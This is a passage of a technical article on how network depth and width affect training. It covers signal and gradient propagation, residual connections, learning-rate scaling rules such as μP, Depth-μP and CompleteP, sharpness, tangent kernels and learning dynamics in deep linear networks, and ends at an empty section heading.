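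The typical signal is also smaller than the average one. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with layers that multiply a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared distance stays the same because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1. But most networks have about as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, and each pair of the two multiplies the squared distance by 0.99. For ReLU networks with weight variance $2/n$, the typical mean square falls by a factor of about $e^{-2.5/n}$ per layer.

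The table applies these formulas to plain ReLU versions of the running pair and to a much narrower network.

| | 36 layers, width 1,530 | 9 layers, width 3,060 | 96 layers, width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reciprocal widths | 0.024 | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the final mean square, relative to its average | 35% | 12% | 3,700% |
| Typical final mean square, relative to the input | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

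The sum is eight times larger in the deep network than in the wide one, but it is small in both, so random fluctuations would not stop either network from training. They matter more in small experiments with narrow layers, so results from those experiments may exaggerate how much depth hurts training in a billion-weight model.

Caesar trained networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data, using 100 sets of starting weights for each rule. The networks had no normalisation or residual connections.

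| Activation function and starting weights | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, variance $1/n$ | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, edge of chaos corrected for width | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| ReLU, variance $2/n$ | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| ReLU, variance corrected for width | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Leaky ReLU, adjusted for depth and width | 94.0% | 92.5% |

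The tanh networks on the edge of chaos also used a signal size chosen for their depth and a rescaled first layer, and these two changes account for most of their advantage over the $1/n$ rule. The correction for width made a large difference to the gradients. In one example at width 64, it raised the typical squared gradient 96 layers below the output from 8 to 83 per cent of its value at the output. But the accuracy of the 96-layer tanh networks rose by only one percentage point with the correction, which is within the statistical error.

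The correction didn't help the 96-layer ReLU networks either, so a shrinking signal is probably not their main problem. A more likely cause is that ReLU layers push all inputs towards the same direction. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, and Caesar chose that number to limit how much the differences between inputs shrink over the whole depth. The 92.5 per cent is an average over the 79 networks that did not diverge. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 trained and averaged 91.1 per cent.

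### What residual connections change

Hanin's results on gradients are for plain fully connected networks, and the 2018 paper warns that they do not carry over directly to convolutional, residual or recurrent ones. Hanin and Rolnick analysed residual networks in which a scale $\eta_\ell$ multiplies each layer's contribution:

$$a^{(\ell+1)} = a^{(\ell)} + \eta_\ell\, f\!\left(a^{(\ell)}\right)$$

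The average signal size grows exponentially with the sum of the scales. If this sum stays bounded as the number of layers increases, both the average and the fluctuations stay bounded, even when the layers are narrow. In an experiment with layers five units wide, the signal grew exponentially when every scale was 1 but levelled off when each scale was a fixed fraction of the one before. Masato Taki proposed setting every scale to $1/L$, which makes the sum 1 for both the 36-layer and the 9-layer network.

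Many transformers normalise the input to each layer instead. Suppose the running sum starts with a mean square of 1 and each layer adds an independent random vector with the same mean square. The total grows by 1 per layer, reaching 37 in the deep network, which has 36 layers, and 10 in the wide one, which has 9. Without normalisation, each layer would add a vector as large as the current sum, so the mean square would double at every layer and reach 69 billion after 36 layers.

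In this simple model with normalisation, the squared error grows by the same factors of 37 and 10 during the backward pass. The first layers therefore receive larger errors than the last, the opposite of the gradient starvation that Fahim and Karim propose for transformers. Each of the last layers, however, adds only a small change to a large sum.

Residual connections became widely used because they addressed a problem that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, 2015) called degradation. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a plain convolutional network raised its training error. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered the training error. The deeper network also had enough capacity, since it could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed the signal on unchanged. Training failed to find such a solution. Residual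 connections make it easy to find, because each extra layer only has to add zero to its input.

The plain networks in that study used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, and He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why the deeper ones trained worse. A plain network can therefore train worse than a shallower one even when its signals and gradients are a healthy size.

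Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, compared three families of image networks on CIFAR-10, VGG (plain), ResNet (residual connections) and GoogLeNet (parallel branches). They defined effective depth as the average length of the paths through a network. A residual connection adds a path that skips a block, so ResNet-34 has an effective depth of 18, close to VGG-19's 19.

| Network | Layers | Effective depth | Parameters | Accuracy |
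|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 11 | 132 million | 69.1% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 16 | 138 million | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 19 | 144 million | 71.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 10 | 11.7 million | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 18 | 21.8 million | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 | 25.6 million | 76.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 14.3 | 6.8 million | 72.4% |

As depth increased, accuracy levelled off in the VGG family but kept rising in the ResNet family. Gradients weakened in the deeper VGG networks and stayed fairly stable in the other two families, although all the networks used batch normalisation. This fits the idea that residual connections make depth easier to use, but it is weak evidence about shape. The parameter counts differ up to twentyfold, every network had the same initial learning rate, and VGG accuracy never fell with depth, so the experiment did not reproduce degradation. Effective depth predicted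 accuracy no better than the number of layers did, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 respectively.

The accuracies need confirmation because networks of these types usually exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the three ResNet scores are nearly identical to those PyTorch lists for the same networks on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 categories.

### What to log in the first steps

The check takes a few minutes. It runs one fixed batch of real data forward and backward through each network before the first update, and records the quantities below for every layer. It then repeats the measurement after 1, 10 and 100 steps, and with several random seeds.

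| Quantity per layer | Vanishing | Healthy | Exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean square of the activations | Falls by a steady factor per layer | Roughly level in a plain network, steady growth in a residual one | Multiplies at each layer, or overflows |
| Mean square of the error $\delta$ | Shrinks steadily towards the first layer | Within about a factor of ten between the first and last layers in a plain network | Grows steadily towards the first layer |
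| Correlation between the activations for two inputs | Approaches 1 for every pair | Still differs between similar and dissimilar pairs | Falls to the same low value even for nearly identical inputs |
| Size of the weight change in one step, relative to the weights | Close to zero in some layers | Small and of similar size across layers | Close to 1 or above |

The factor of ten is a cautious working value. The rule of six depth scales allows a loss by a factor of about $e^6 \approx 400$, and a change that large is a clear warning. The change per layer is more useful for diagnosis than the total change. If the mean square activation in a plain ReLU network falls from 1 in the first layer to 0.025 in the thirty-sixth, the factor per layer is $0.025^{1/35} \approx 0.9$, and the weight variance should be about 11 per cent higher.

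In a residual network, it helps to record the running sum and each layer's contribution separately. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, while the harmless growth of a normalised transformer flattens out. The weight change matters because optimisers such as AdamW can turn small gradients into normal-sized steps. Gradient clipping, which is common for language models, would hide an explosion, so gradients should be measured before they are clipped. Some transformers start with zeros in the last matrix of each stage, so the other weights in that stage should have zero gradient at the first step and nonzero gradients soon after.

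If a plain network fails the check, Mishkin and Matas (2015) offer a simple remedy in *All you need is a good init*. They start each layer with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of vectors, and then rescale the weights one layer at a time, from first to last, until each layer's output has a variance of 1. Orthogonal matrices also reduce the random fluctuations, and in Caesar's experiments these matrices raised the accuracy of 96-layer tanh networks from 71 to 94 per cent under the $1/n$ rule. Rescaling the outputs fixes only the forward signal, so the errors on the backward pass need to be checked again afterwards.

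## Setting the learning rate for each shape

Once signals and gradients reach every layer of both networks, the experimenter has to choose a learning rate for each network. The best rate depends on depth and width because each training step changes the output through every unit in every layer at once.

### How a step adds up over units and layers

The optimisers Adam and AdamW rescale each gradient, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ in one step. The gradient sets only the direction, which for a given unit depends on the sign of the activation that the weight multiplies. The changes to a unit's $n$ weights therefore all push its sum in the same direction, and the sum changes in proportion to $\eta n$.

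The changes also add up over layers. Suppose each layer of a residual network multiplies its contribution by a factor $b$ before adding it to the running sum. Every layer's update lowers the loss, so the $L$ changes tend to line up instead of cancelling, and in total

$$\text{change in the output} \propto \eta\, b\, L\, n$$

With the same $\eta$ and $b$, the deep network's output moves twice as far as the wide one's, because $36 \times 1{,}530$ is twice $9 \times 3{,}060$. This is a rough estimate for the first step, and it leaves out normalisation and how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another.

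Depth matters even more in plain networks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, derived a learning rate for ReLU networks by requiring that one step of gradient descent change the sums in every layer by the same typical amount, regardless of network size. The rate falls as $L^{-3/2}$, so it is eight times lower at 36 layers than at 9. In small fully connected networks with various connection patterns, the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.84 with those found by grid search. The derivation covers only the start of training and leaves out normalisation, so it does not give a rate for transformers.

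### Sharpness and the stability limit

For a single weight with the loss $C = \lambda w^2/2$, the curvature is $\lambda$ and the slope is $\lambda w$. A training step gives

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

The weight approaches the minimum if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. Above 2, each step carries the weight past the minimum to a point farther away than where it started. In a network, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first, so gradient descent is stable only while that curvature, called the sharpness, is below $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200.

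This limit assumes a fixed curvature, but the sharpness changes during training. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) tracked sharpness in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with plain gradient descent on small batches. After a short and sometimes violent early phase, the sharpness stayed level for a while and then rose slowly. With a squared-error loss, it settled near $2/\eta$. Two networks can therefore differ in sharpness late in training simply because they had different learning rates.

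Kalra and Barkeshli mapped the early phase using the number $c = \eta\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the sharpness at the start. With squared error, a $c$ above about 2 leads to a marked drop in sharpness. At higher values the loss first rises and then falls as the network settles in a flatter region, and at still higher values the sharpness also rises at first. Beyond that, training diverges. The boundaries in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were very different:

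| Value of $c$ at which | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| The loss first rises | 2.82 | 36.75 |
| The sharpness first rises | 5.65 | 39.39 |
| Training reaches its limit before divergence | 17.14 | 48.50 |

The textbook limit of 2 is nearly right for the first network and far too low for the second. By the rule $Ln^2$, the first network has about eight times as many weights, so this comparison isn't at equal parameter count. However, Kalra and Barkeshli also varied depth and width separately, averaging over ten sets of starting weights, and found that more depth and less width each raised the value of $c$ at which the loss first rises. A larger $c$ doesn't necessarily mean a larger learning rate, because $\lambda_0$ also differs between networks.

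A small linear model shows how width enters. It has one hidden layer, computes $f = u \cdot v/\sqrt{n}$ from two lists of $n$ weights, and has a target of 0. If $T$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, one step of gradient descent gives

$$f \leftarrow f\left(1 - \eta T + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{n}\right), \qquad T \leftarrow T + \frac{\eta f^2}{n}\left(\eta T - 4\right)$$

When $f = 1$, $T = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the learning rate is at its nominal limit. With 512 units, one step takes $f$ to −0.998 and leaves $T$ near 2, so the loss hardly falls. With 2 units, one step takes $f$ to −0.5 and $T$ to 1, so the narrow network moves to a flatter region.

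The terms that depend on width contain the starting output $f$ and vanish if it is zero. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, the point at which the loss first rises no longer depended on depth or width. Starting this way removes one reason for two shapes to need different learning rates. The map covers fully connected networks with a depth-to-width ratio up to about 1/16. Both shapes in the running pair have lower ratios, but AdamW rescales each gradient, so the map's numerical limits do not apply to transformers trained with it.

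### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. For a network with one output $f$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, its entry for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$K(x, x') = \sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_p}$$

and a small step of gradient descent on $x'$ changes the output for $x$ by

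$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, K(x, x')\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial f(x')}$$

The earlier example, $z = 3x + 1$ with a loss of $z^2$, had one adjustable weight, the 3. The slope of the output with respect to that weight is $x$, so $K(x, x') = x x'$. A gradient step on $x' = 2$ with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the output for that input by $-0.01 \times 4 \times 14 = -0.56$, which lowers it from 7 to 6.44. The step also changes the output for $x = 1$ by $-0.28$, although that input was not in the batch.

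In lazy training, the weights change so little that the kernel stays almost constant. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and each pattern in the data has a fixed learning speed. In feature learning, the features change substantially to fit the task, and the kernel changes with them.

Even a small network can train lazily for part of a run. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) fitted synthetic particle-physics data with a network of 763 weights and described its training with a formula that assumes the kernel changes slowly. A few of the kernel's strongest patterns were enough to recover the true curves. The network learned the weaker patterns later, and these mostly carried noise.

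### Why very wide networks can stop learning features

A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units can be written as $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(u_i x)$. The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the starting output about the same size at any width. It also appears in the gradient of each $u_i$, so each hidden unit changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in one step. The output sums $n$ of these changes, each multiplied by another $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its total change does not depend on $n$. A wide network can therefore fit its data while each unit changes very little. In the running pair, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.026 for the deep network and 0.018 for the wide one.

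This choice of scales is called the neural tangent parameterisation. A parameterisation is a set of rules for how the starting weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers change with network size. Under this one, if depth is fixed and width goes to infinity, the kernel stays constant during training.

The kernel does not freeze if depth grows along with width. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for plain ReLU networks. Up to constant factors,

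$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K]^2} \simeq e^{5L/n}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta K]}{\eta\,\mathbb{E}[K]} \simeq \frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}$$

where $K$ is the entry of one input with itself, $\Delta K$ is its change in the first step and $n_0$ is the number of inputs. The left-hand formula describes the differences between random starts, which depend on the same ratio as the initial fluctuations of the gradients. The exponential is only 1.12 for the deep shape and 1.01 for the wide one.

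The right-hand formula describes feature learning. If $n_0$ is the same for both networks, the factor $L^2/n$ makes the deep network's kernel move about 32 times as far as the shallow network's at the same learning rate. The average kernel is proportional to $L$, and in wide networks with squared error the sharpness is close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, so the deep network needs about a quarter of the learning rate. With that correction, its kernel moves about eight times as far, the same factor by which the depth-to-width ratios differ.

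In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended the analysis from the first step to the trained network, comparing the infinite-width prediction with corrections that depend on depth and layer widths. A larger depth-to-width ratio, $L/n$, brings more feature learning but also more variation between random starts. Hanin and Nica conjectured that there is a useful middle range where $L/n$ is small enough for stable training but not zero.

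A serious objection to using this theory to choose a shape is that the freezing comes from the neural tangent parameterisation, and other parameterisations let the features change at any width. On this view, the theory describes the harm done by poorly chosen scales rather than anything basic about depth and width.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, answered by connecting the two kinds of parameterisation. A number $s$ runs from 0, the neural tangent choice, to 1, the maximal update choice, which shrinks the starting output so that the features can move more. The leading effect of feature learning is proportional to

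$$\gamma = \frac{L}{n^{1-s}}$$

At fixed depth, only $s = 1$ preserves feature learning as width grows. For any other $s$, increasing the depth in proportion to $n^{1-s}$ preserves it. The objection is therefore right that the importance of $L/n$ depends on the parameterisation, but depth matters throughout the family. At $s = 0$, $\gamma$ is 0.024 for the deep shape and 0.003 for the wide one. The corresponding values are 0.92 and 0.16 at $s = 1/2$, and 36 and 9 at $s = 1$, so the deep shape's $\gamma$ is four to eight times the wide shape's. Yaida's calculations concern plain networks with smooth activation functions and are reliable only for small $\gamma$, so near $s = 1$ they can't predict how much the shapes will differ.

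### μP and Depth-μP

If networks of every size change their features by the same amount per step, they should train similarly, and the best learning rate should carry over from small networks to large ones. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, keeps this change the same across widths. With Adam, the learning rate for the weights inside the layers is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, so $\eta n$ stays constant. The starting variance of these weights is also proportional to $1/n$, and the network divides its output by a factor proportional to $n$. The embedding table's learning rate stays the same at every width, because each token's embedding is a single row of the table and not a sum over $n$ inputs.

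For depth, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, proposed Depth-μP. It multiplies each layer's contribution by $a/\sqrt{L}$ and, with Adam, sets the learning rate to $\eta/\sqrt{L}$, where $a$ and $\eta$ are constants tuned on a small network. The two factors have different purposes:

- At the start, the $L$ contributions are independent random vectors. Their mean squares add up to $L \times (1/\sqrt{L})^2 = 1$, so the running sum does not grow with depth.
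- After a step, each layer's weights have changed by about $1/\sqrt{L}$. The factor on the contribution reduces the effect to $1/L$, and because the $L$ changes line up, their total is 1.

When depth increases from 9 to 36 layers at the same width, both factors halve, from 1/3 to 1/6. The total effect of a step stays the same, since $9 \times \frac13 \times \frac13$ and $36 \times \frac16 \times \frac16$ both equal 1. Plain gradient descent can keep the same learning rate, because the gradient already contains the factor $1/\sqrt{L}$. Adam removes that factor when it rescales the gradient, so the learning rate has to restore it.

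The 36-layer network in the running pair is also half as wide as the 9-layer one, so μP doubles its rate. The two corrections cancel, so both networks use the same Adam rate, but the 36-layer one has half the factor on each contribution. The Adam rate is the same for any two shapes with equal $Ln^2$. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues found the same best rate for every shape of a given design, although their networks did not follow Depth-μP and they tried only four rates.

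*Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) tested the $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor on image networks. Under μP alone, the best learning rate after 20 passes through CIFAR-10 carried over between widths but shifted with depth. With the factor added, it carried over across depths as well, and networks of different depths had very similar learning curves, especially early in training. Normalisation layers gave part of the same benefit. Vision transformers also kept a common best rate, and those with the factor kept improving at depths where the normalised ones without it had levelled off.

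### Where Depth-μP fails

The argument for Depth-μP assumes that each residual block (the layers that a residual connection bypasses) has one weight matrix. The feed-forward stage of a transformer has at least two. Yang and colleagues themselves showed that when a block has more than one matrix, the best learning rate shifts with depth, including in a transformer trained on web text.

*Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) traces the problem to the first matrix in a two-matrix residual block. The paper's theory, neural feature dynamics, describes how a residual network's features and backward errors evolve together as width and depth go to infinity. The first matrix produces the block's internal features, and the second turns them into a contribution to the running sum. Under Depth-μP, training changes the internal features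 by only about $1/\sqrt{L}$, so the change at 36 layers is half that at 9. The second matrix keeps learning at the normal speed.

Their fix multiplies the first matrix's learning rate by $\sqrt{L}$. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, the best base rate without the fix was about 0.5 at depth 3 and 1 at depths 6 and 9. With the fix, it was 0.5 at all three depths. The fix also lowered training and test losses in a 64-block network.

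These were small image networks trained with plain gradient descent, and the estimate $\eta b L n$ suggests a problem at greater depth. When the first matrices change by an amount that does not shrink with $L$, and each block's factor is $1/\sqrt{L}$, the combined effect of these changes on the output grows as $\sqrt{L}$, so it would double between 9 and 36 blocks. This growth may be tolerable at the depths tested, but it is a reason to check for instability before using the repair in a deep transformer.

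### CompleteP

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, made a different change. Their parameterisation, CompleteP, multiplies each block's contribution by $1/L$ and keeps the Adam rate independent of depth. To see why this helps, take a block with two single weights and a factor $L^{-\alpha}$:

$$h \leftarrow h + L^{-\alpha}\, w_2 w_1 h$$

If a step changes the weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the contribution changes by

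$$L^{-\alpha}\, h\,\left(w_2\Delta_1 + w_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ must be proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$ to keep the total over all layers constant. The last term, in which the two weights act together, is therefore smaller than the others by a factor of $L^{\alpha-1}$. For Depth-μP, $\alpha = 1/2$ and this factor is 1/3 at 9 layers and 1/6 at 36, so each block responds to training more like a linear model as depth increases. With $\alpha = 1$, this factor is the same at every depth, which Dey and colleagues call complete feature learning.

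The table gives the settings for the 36-layer network as multiples of those for the 9-layer one, counting the change in width.

| Setting | μP | Depth-μP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on each block's contribution, $b$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Adam learning rate inside the layers, $\eta$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Starting variance inside the layers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AdamW's small constant $\epsilon$ inside the layers | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
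| Estimated change in the output, $\eta b L n$ | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. In longer runs, with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss depended less on the learning rate, but CompleteP still did best.

Yang and colleagues argued against $\alpha = 1$ because it makes neighbouring layers produce nearly the same outputs, which wastes depth, but the results on transformers so far favour CompleteP. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the same kind of scaling worked for every optimiser it tested. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) derived the $1/L$ factor from bounds on how fast the loss and its slope can change, without assuming particular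 starting weights or one matrix per block. The best learning rate for its GPT-2 models stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers with Muon and MOGA, two optimisers that control the size of whole matrix updates.

Over a smaller range of depths, the $1/\sqrt{L}$ rule for the learning rate can also work in transformers. *Loop-μP* (2026) trained models with 12, 24 and 48 layers, the same fourfold range of depth as in the running pair, on 10 billion tokens. The same base rate, divided by the square root of relative depth, was best for all three. A scaling rule is therefore a good starting point for a sweep, but the sweep is still needed to find the best rate.

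### A small sweep for each shape

The experimenter first chooses one parameterisation for both shapes and uses it to tune a small network. Suppose a 9-layer network of width 765 does best with an Adam learning rate of 0.002 for the weights inside its layers. CompleteP then predicts a rate of 0.0005 for the wide network, which is four times as wide as the small one, and 0.001 for the deep network, which is twice as wide. In the deep network, the factor that multiplies each block's contribution must also be a quarter of its value in the small network.

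Each full-sized network then trains at a quarter, half, one, two and four times its predicted rate, with the same data and a complete schedule. If that takes too much compute, short runs can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues, for example, picked the rate with the lowest training loss after one pass through the data. At least three full-length runs around the apparent best rate should follow the short ones.

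A coarse learning rate sweep can create or hide a gap in loss between shapes. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) swept three rates, 0.3, 1 and 3 in relative units, over a grid of depths and widths. For a model with 8 layers and a width of 512, the losses at 1 and 3 were 4.253 and 4.230. According to the paper, this should not be read as a preference for the higher rate, since a finer sweep put the minimum at about 1.5 to 2. The difference of 0.023 nats is as large as some gaps between shapes.

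Fitting a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate makes better use of the same runs. At a width of 256, that model's losses were 4.508, 4.304 and 4.318. The parabola through these points reaches its minimum loss of 4.287 at a rate of 1.6, which is within the range from the finer sweep. Comparing the two shapes at their fitted minima is fairer than comparing their lowest points on the grid. Running two more seeds at each shape's best rate then shows whether the difference in loss between the shapes exceeds the noise.

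### Signs that the difference was only tuning

The gap between networks shrinks or reverses when each network gets its own learning rate. Chen and colleagues retrained a random sample of image networks from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that had used the same training recipe for all 15,625 of its designs. Learning rates and starting weights suited to each design raised average accuracy by 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on a small version of ImageNet. The differences between networks became smaller, and the ranking changed most among the best networks.

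A better parameterisation can have the same effect. Dey and colleagues compared transformers with 32 and 179 layers, each with about 1.5 billion weights excluding embeddings. Under μP, the loss was 2.302 nats for the shallower model and 2.386 for the deeper one, a gap of 0.084. Under CompleteP the gap was 0.044, so about half of the apparent penalty for depth came from the parameterisation. But they tuned on models with only 2 layers, and tuning on deeper ones would probably have improved μP's results. They also criticise the Gemstones experiments of McLeish and colleagues for lowering the learning rate with depth without making all the matching corrections, which may have put the deeper models at a disadvantage.

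It also helps to plot the loss against the learning rate times the number of steps. Under lazy training with gradient descent, a pattern with kernel eigenvalue $\kappa$ has a remaining error of

$$(1 - \eta\kappa)^t \approx e^{-\eta\kappa t}$$

after $t$ steps, as long as $\eta\kappa$ is small. Only the product $\eta t$ matters, so a network with a rate of 0.0002 needs 20,000 steps to get as far as it would in 10,000 steps at 0.0004. If the 36-layer network had the lower rate and both networks stopped at 10,000 steps, it would look worse simply for having covered half the distance. When the rate follows a schedule, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces $\eta t$.

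If the curves of the two shapes agree on this axis, the difference came from the learning rate. Different shapes can also have different eigenvalues, so a better axis is often Kalra and Barkeshli's product of $c$ and the number of steps, which includes the starting sharpness. If the curves agree only on that axis, one network learns more slowly at the same learning rate, and a higher rate should close the gap. But if the slower network is already at its highest stable rate, the difference in speed is a real effect of shape. Curves that disagree on both axes are weaker evidence of such an effect, because large steps, feature learning and AdamW's rescaling can each separate the curves of even two runs of the same network at different rates.

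## Explaining the learning curve through the product of the layers

Even after careful tuning, one network's loss may fall steadily from the first step, while the loss of a network with a different shape stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Much of this difference arises because the weights along a path through a network are multiplied together, so how fast one layer learns depends on the weights in all the others.

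### Weights that multiply and weights that add

A small example is a chain of three weights, $y = w_1 w_2 w_3$. The slope of the output with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2 w_3$. If all three weights are 0.5, the output is 0.125 and every slope is 0.25. Raising $w_3$ to 1 doubles the slopes for $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 0.5, although those two weights have not changed. In a sum, $y = w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, every slope is 1 whatever the other weights are.

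The gradient of the loss is also proportional to the remaining error. With a target of 1 and a loss of $(1-y)^2/2$, the size of the gradient for $w_1$ is $0.25 \times 0.875 \approx 0.22$ before the change and $0.5 \times 0.75 \approx 0.38$ after it. Growth in one weight speeds up the others in a chain of small weights, so learning starts slowly and accelerates. Weights in a sum affect one another only through the error, which shrinks as they approach the target.

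Residual connections weaken this effect. If each layer multiplies its input by $1 + w$, the slope for $w_1$ is $(1 + w_2)(1 + w_3)$. With all weights at 0.5, the slope is 2.25, and raising $w_3$ to 1 increases it by one third, to 3. With all weights at zero, the slope is 1, whereas in the plain chain it would be 0 and the weights would not change.

### The equation for one pattern

A deep linear network, which has no activation functions, is a chain of this kind with matrices in place of single weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such networks learn. It breaks the task into patterns, each linking one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs. The strength $s$ of a pattern is the correlation between the two in the training data. In data about animals, the split between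 birds and fish might be a strong pattern and the difference between two songbirds a weak one.

The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that at the start each layer hands every pattern to the next layer without mixing it with others. Each pattern then has its own chain of $L$ weights, one per layer, whose product $a$ has to grow to $s$. For the loss $(s-a)^2/2$ and very small steps, each weight changes at the rate

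$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = (s - a)\,\frac{a}{w_j}$$

where the time $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Multiplying both sides by $w_j$ gives $a(s-a)$ on the right for every layer. The squares of all the weights therefore grow at the same rate, and the differences between them never change. The layers are balanced if these differences are zero, in which case every weight equals $a^{1/L}$. Each layer then adds $(a/w_j)^2 (s-a) = a^{2-2/L}(s-a)$ to the growth of the product, and the $L$ layers together give

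$$\frac{da}{dt} = L\,a^{2-2/L}\,(s-a)$$

This equation depends on depth but not on width. In a linear network, width only limits how many patterns the network can learn, so a network with a hidden layer of $n$ units ends training with at most the $n$ strongest patterns.

For whole weight matrices, the balance condition is $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$. It makes the main directions of neighbouring layers align. This alignment can also occur in trained ReLU networks.

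### Plateaus, sudden drops and the order of learning

The table applies the equation to two patterns with strengths of 1 and 0.5, both starting from 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

| Layers | Time to half strength, $s = 1$ | Time to half strength, $s = 0.5$ | Progress of the weak pattern when the strong one reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 90% |
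| 2 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 16% |
| 3 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 1.6% |

With one layer, the equation is $da/dt = s - a$, so learning is fastest at the start, and both patterns cover the same fraction of their distance to $s$ in the same time. With two layers, growth is also proportional to $a$. The strong pattern grows at a rate of 0.002 at the start and 0.5 when it is half learned, which is 250 times as fast. With three layers, it grows about 2,000 times as fast when half learned as at the start.

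The loss therefore falls in steps. It starts near 0.625 and hardly moves while both products are tiny. It drops to about 0.125 when the network learns the strong pattern, then stays there until the network learns the weak one, when it drops again. The network learns the strong pattern first because its larger remaining error makes its weights grow faster from the beginning, and multiplying the layers turns this small lead into a large one.

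Saxe and colleagues compared the two-layer solution with simulations on 32 artificial items arranged in a tree of categories. The solution was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, even though those networks mixed the patterns at first. A network with tanh units learned the patterns at similar times, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task.

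### Learning time from 3 to 100 layers

At a fixed learning rate, the factor $L$ would make very deep networks learn quickly, but they need a smaller learning rate than shallow networks to remain stable. The curvature at the solution is $L s^{2-2/L}$, so for a pattern of strength 1 the highest stable rate is proportional to $1/L$. Scaling the learning rate by $1/L$ cancels the factor $L$. As depth grows, the equation then approaches $da/dt = a^2(s-a)$, and the learning time approaches a finite limit.

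Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST with linear networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers including the input. All the hidden layers had 1,000 units, and every pattern started at a strength of 0.001. They trained each depth with twenty learning rates and kept the one that reached a fixed training error in the fewest steps. The learning time rose with depth at first and then levelled off, and the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/L$, as predicted. They measured learning time in steps, and each step takes far more computation in the deepest network. The parameter count also grew from about 0.8 million to 98 million, although the extra weights do not let a linear network represent any new functions.

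The limit is finite but can be large, because the delay is inversely proportional to the starting strength. If the running pair were plain linear networks with learning rates proportional to $1/L$, a pattern of strength 1 that started at 0.001 would take about 2.6 times as many steps to reach half strength in the 36-layer network as in the 9-layer one, but only 1.3 times as many if it started at 0.1.

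Whether learning time grows with depth depends on the starting weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, learning time kept growing with depth if they started from ordinary random weights scaled to preserve the average length of a signal, but not if they started from random orthogonal matrices. A product of many ordinary random matrices keeps the average length by stretching a few directions enormously and shrinking most of the others, so most patterns start out extremely weak. A product of orthogonal matrices preserves length in every direction. The difference in learning time was modest at around six layers and became large only in much deeper networks.

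### When added layers speed up training

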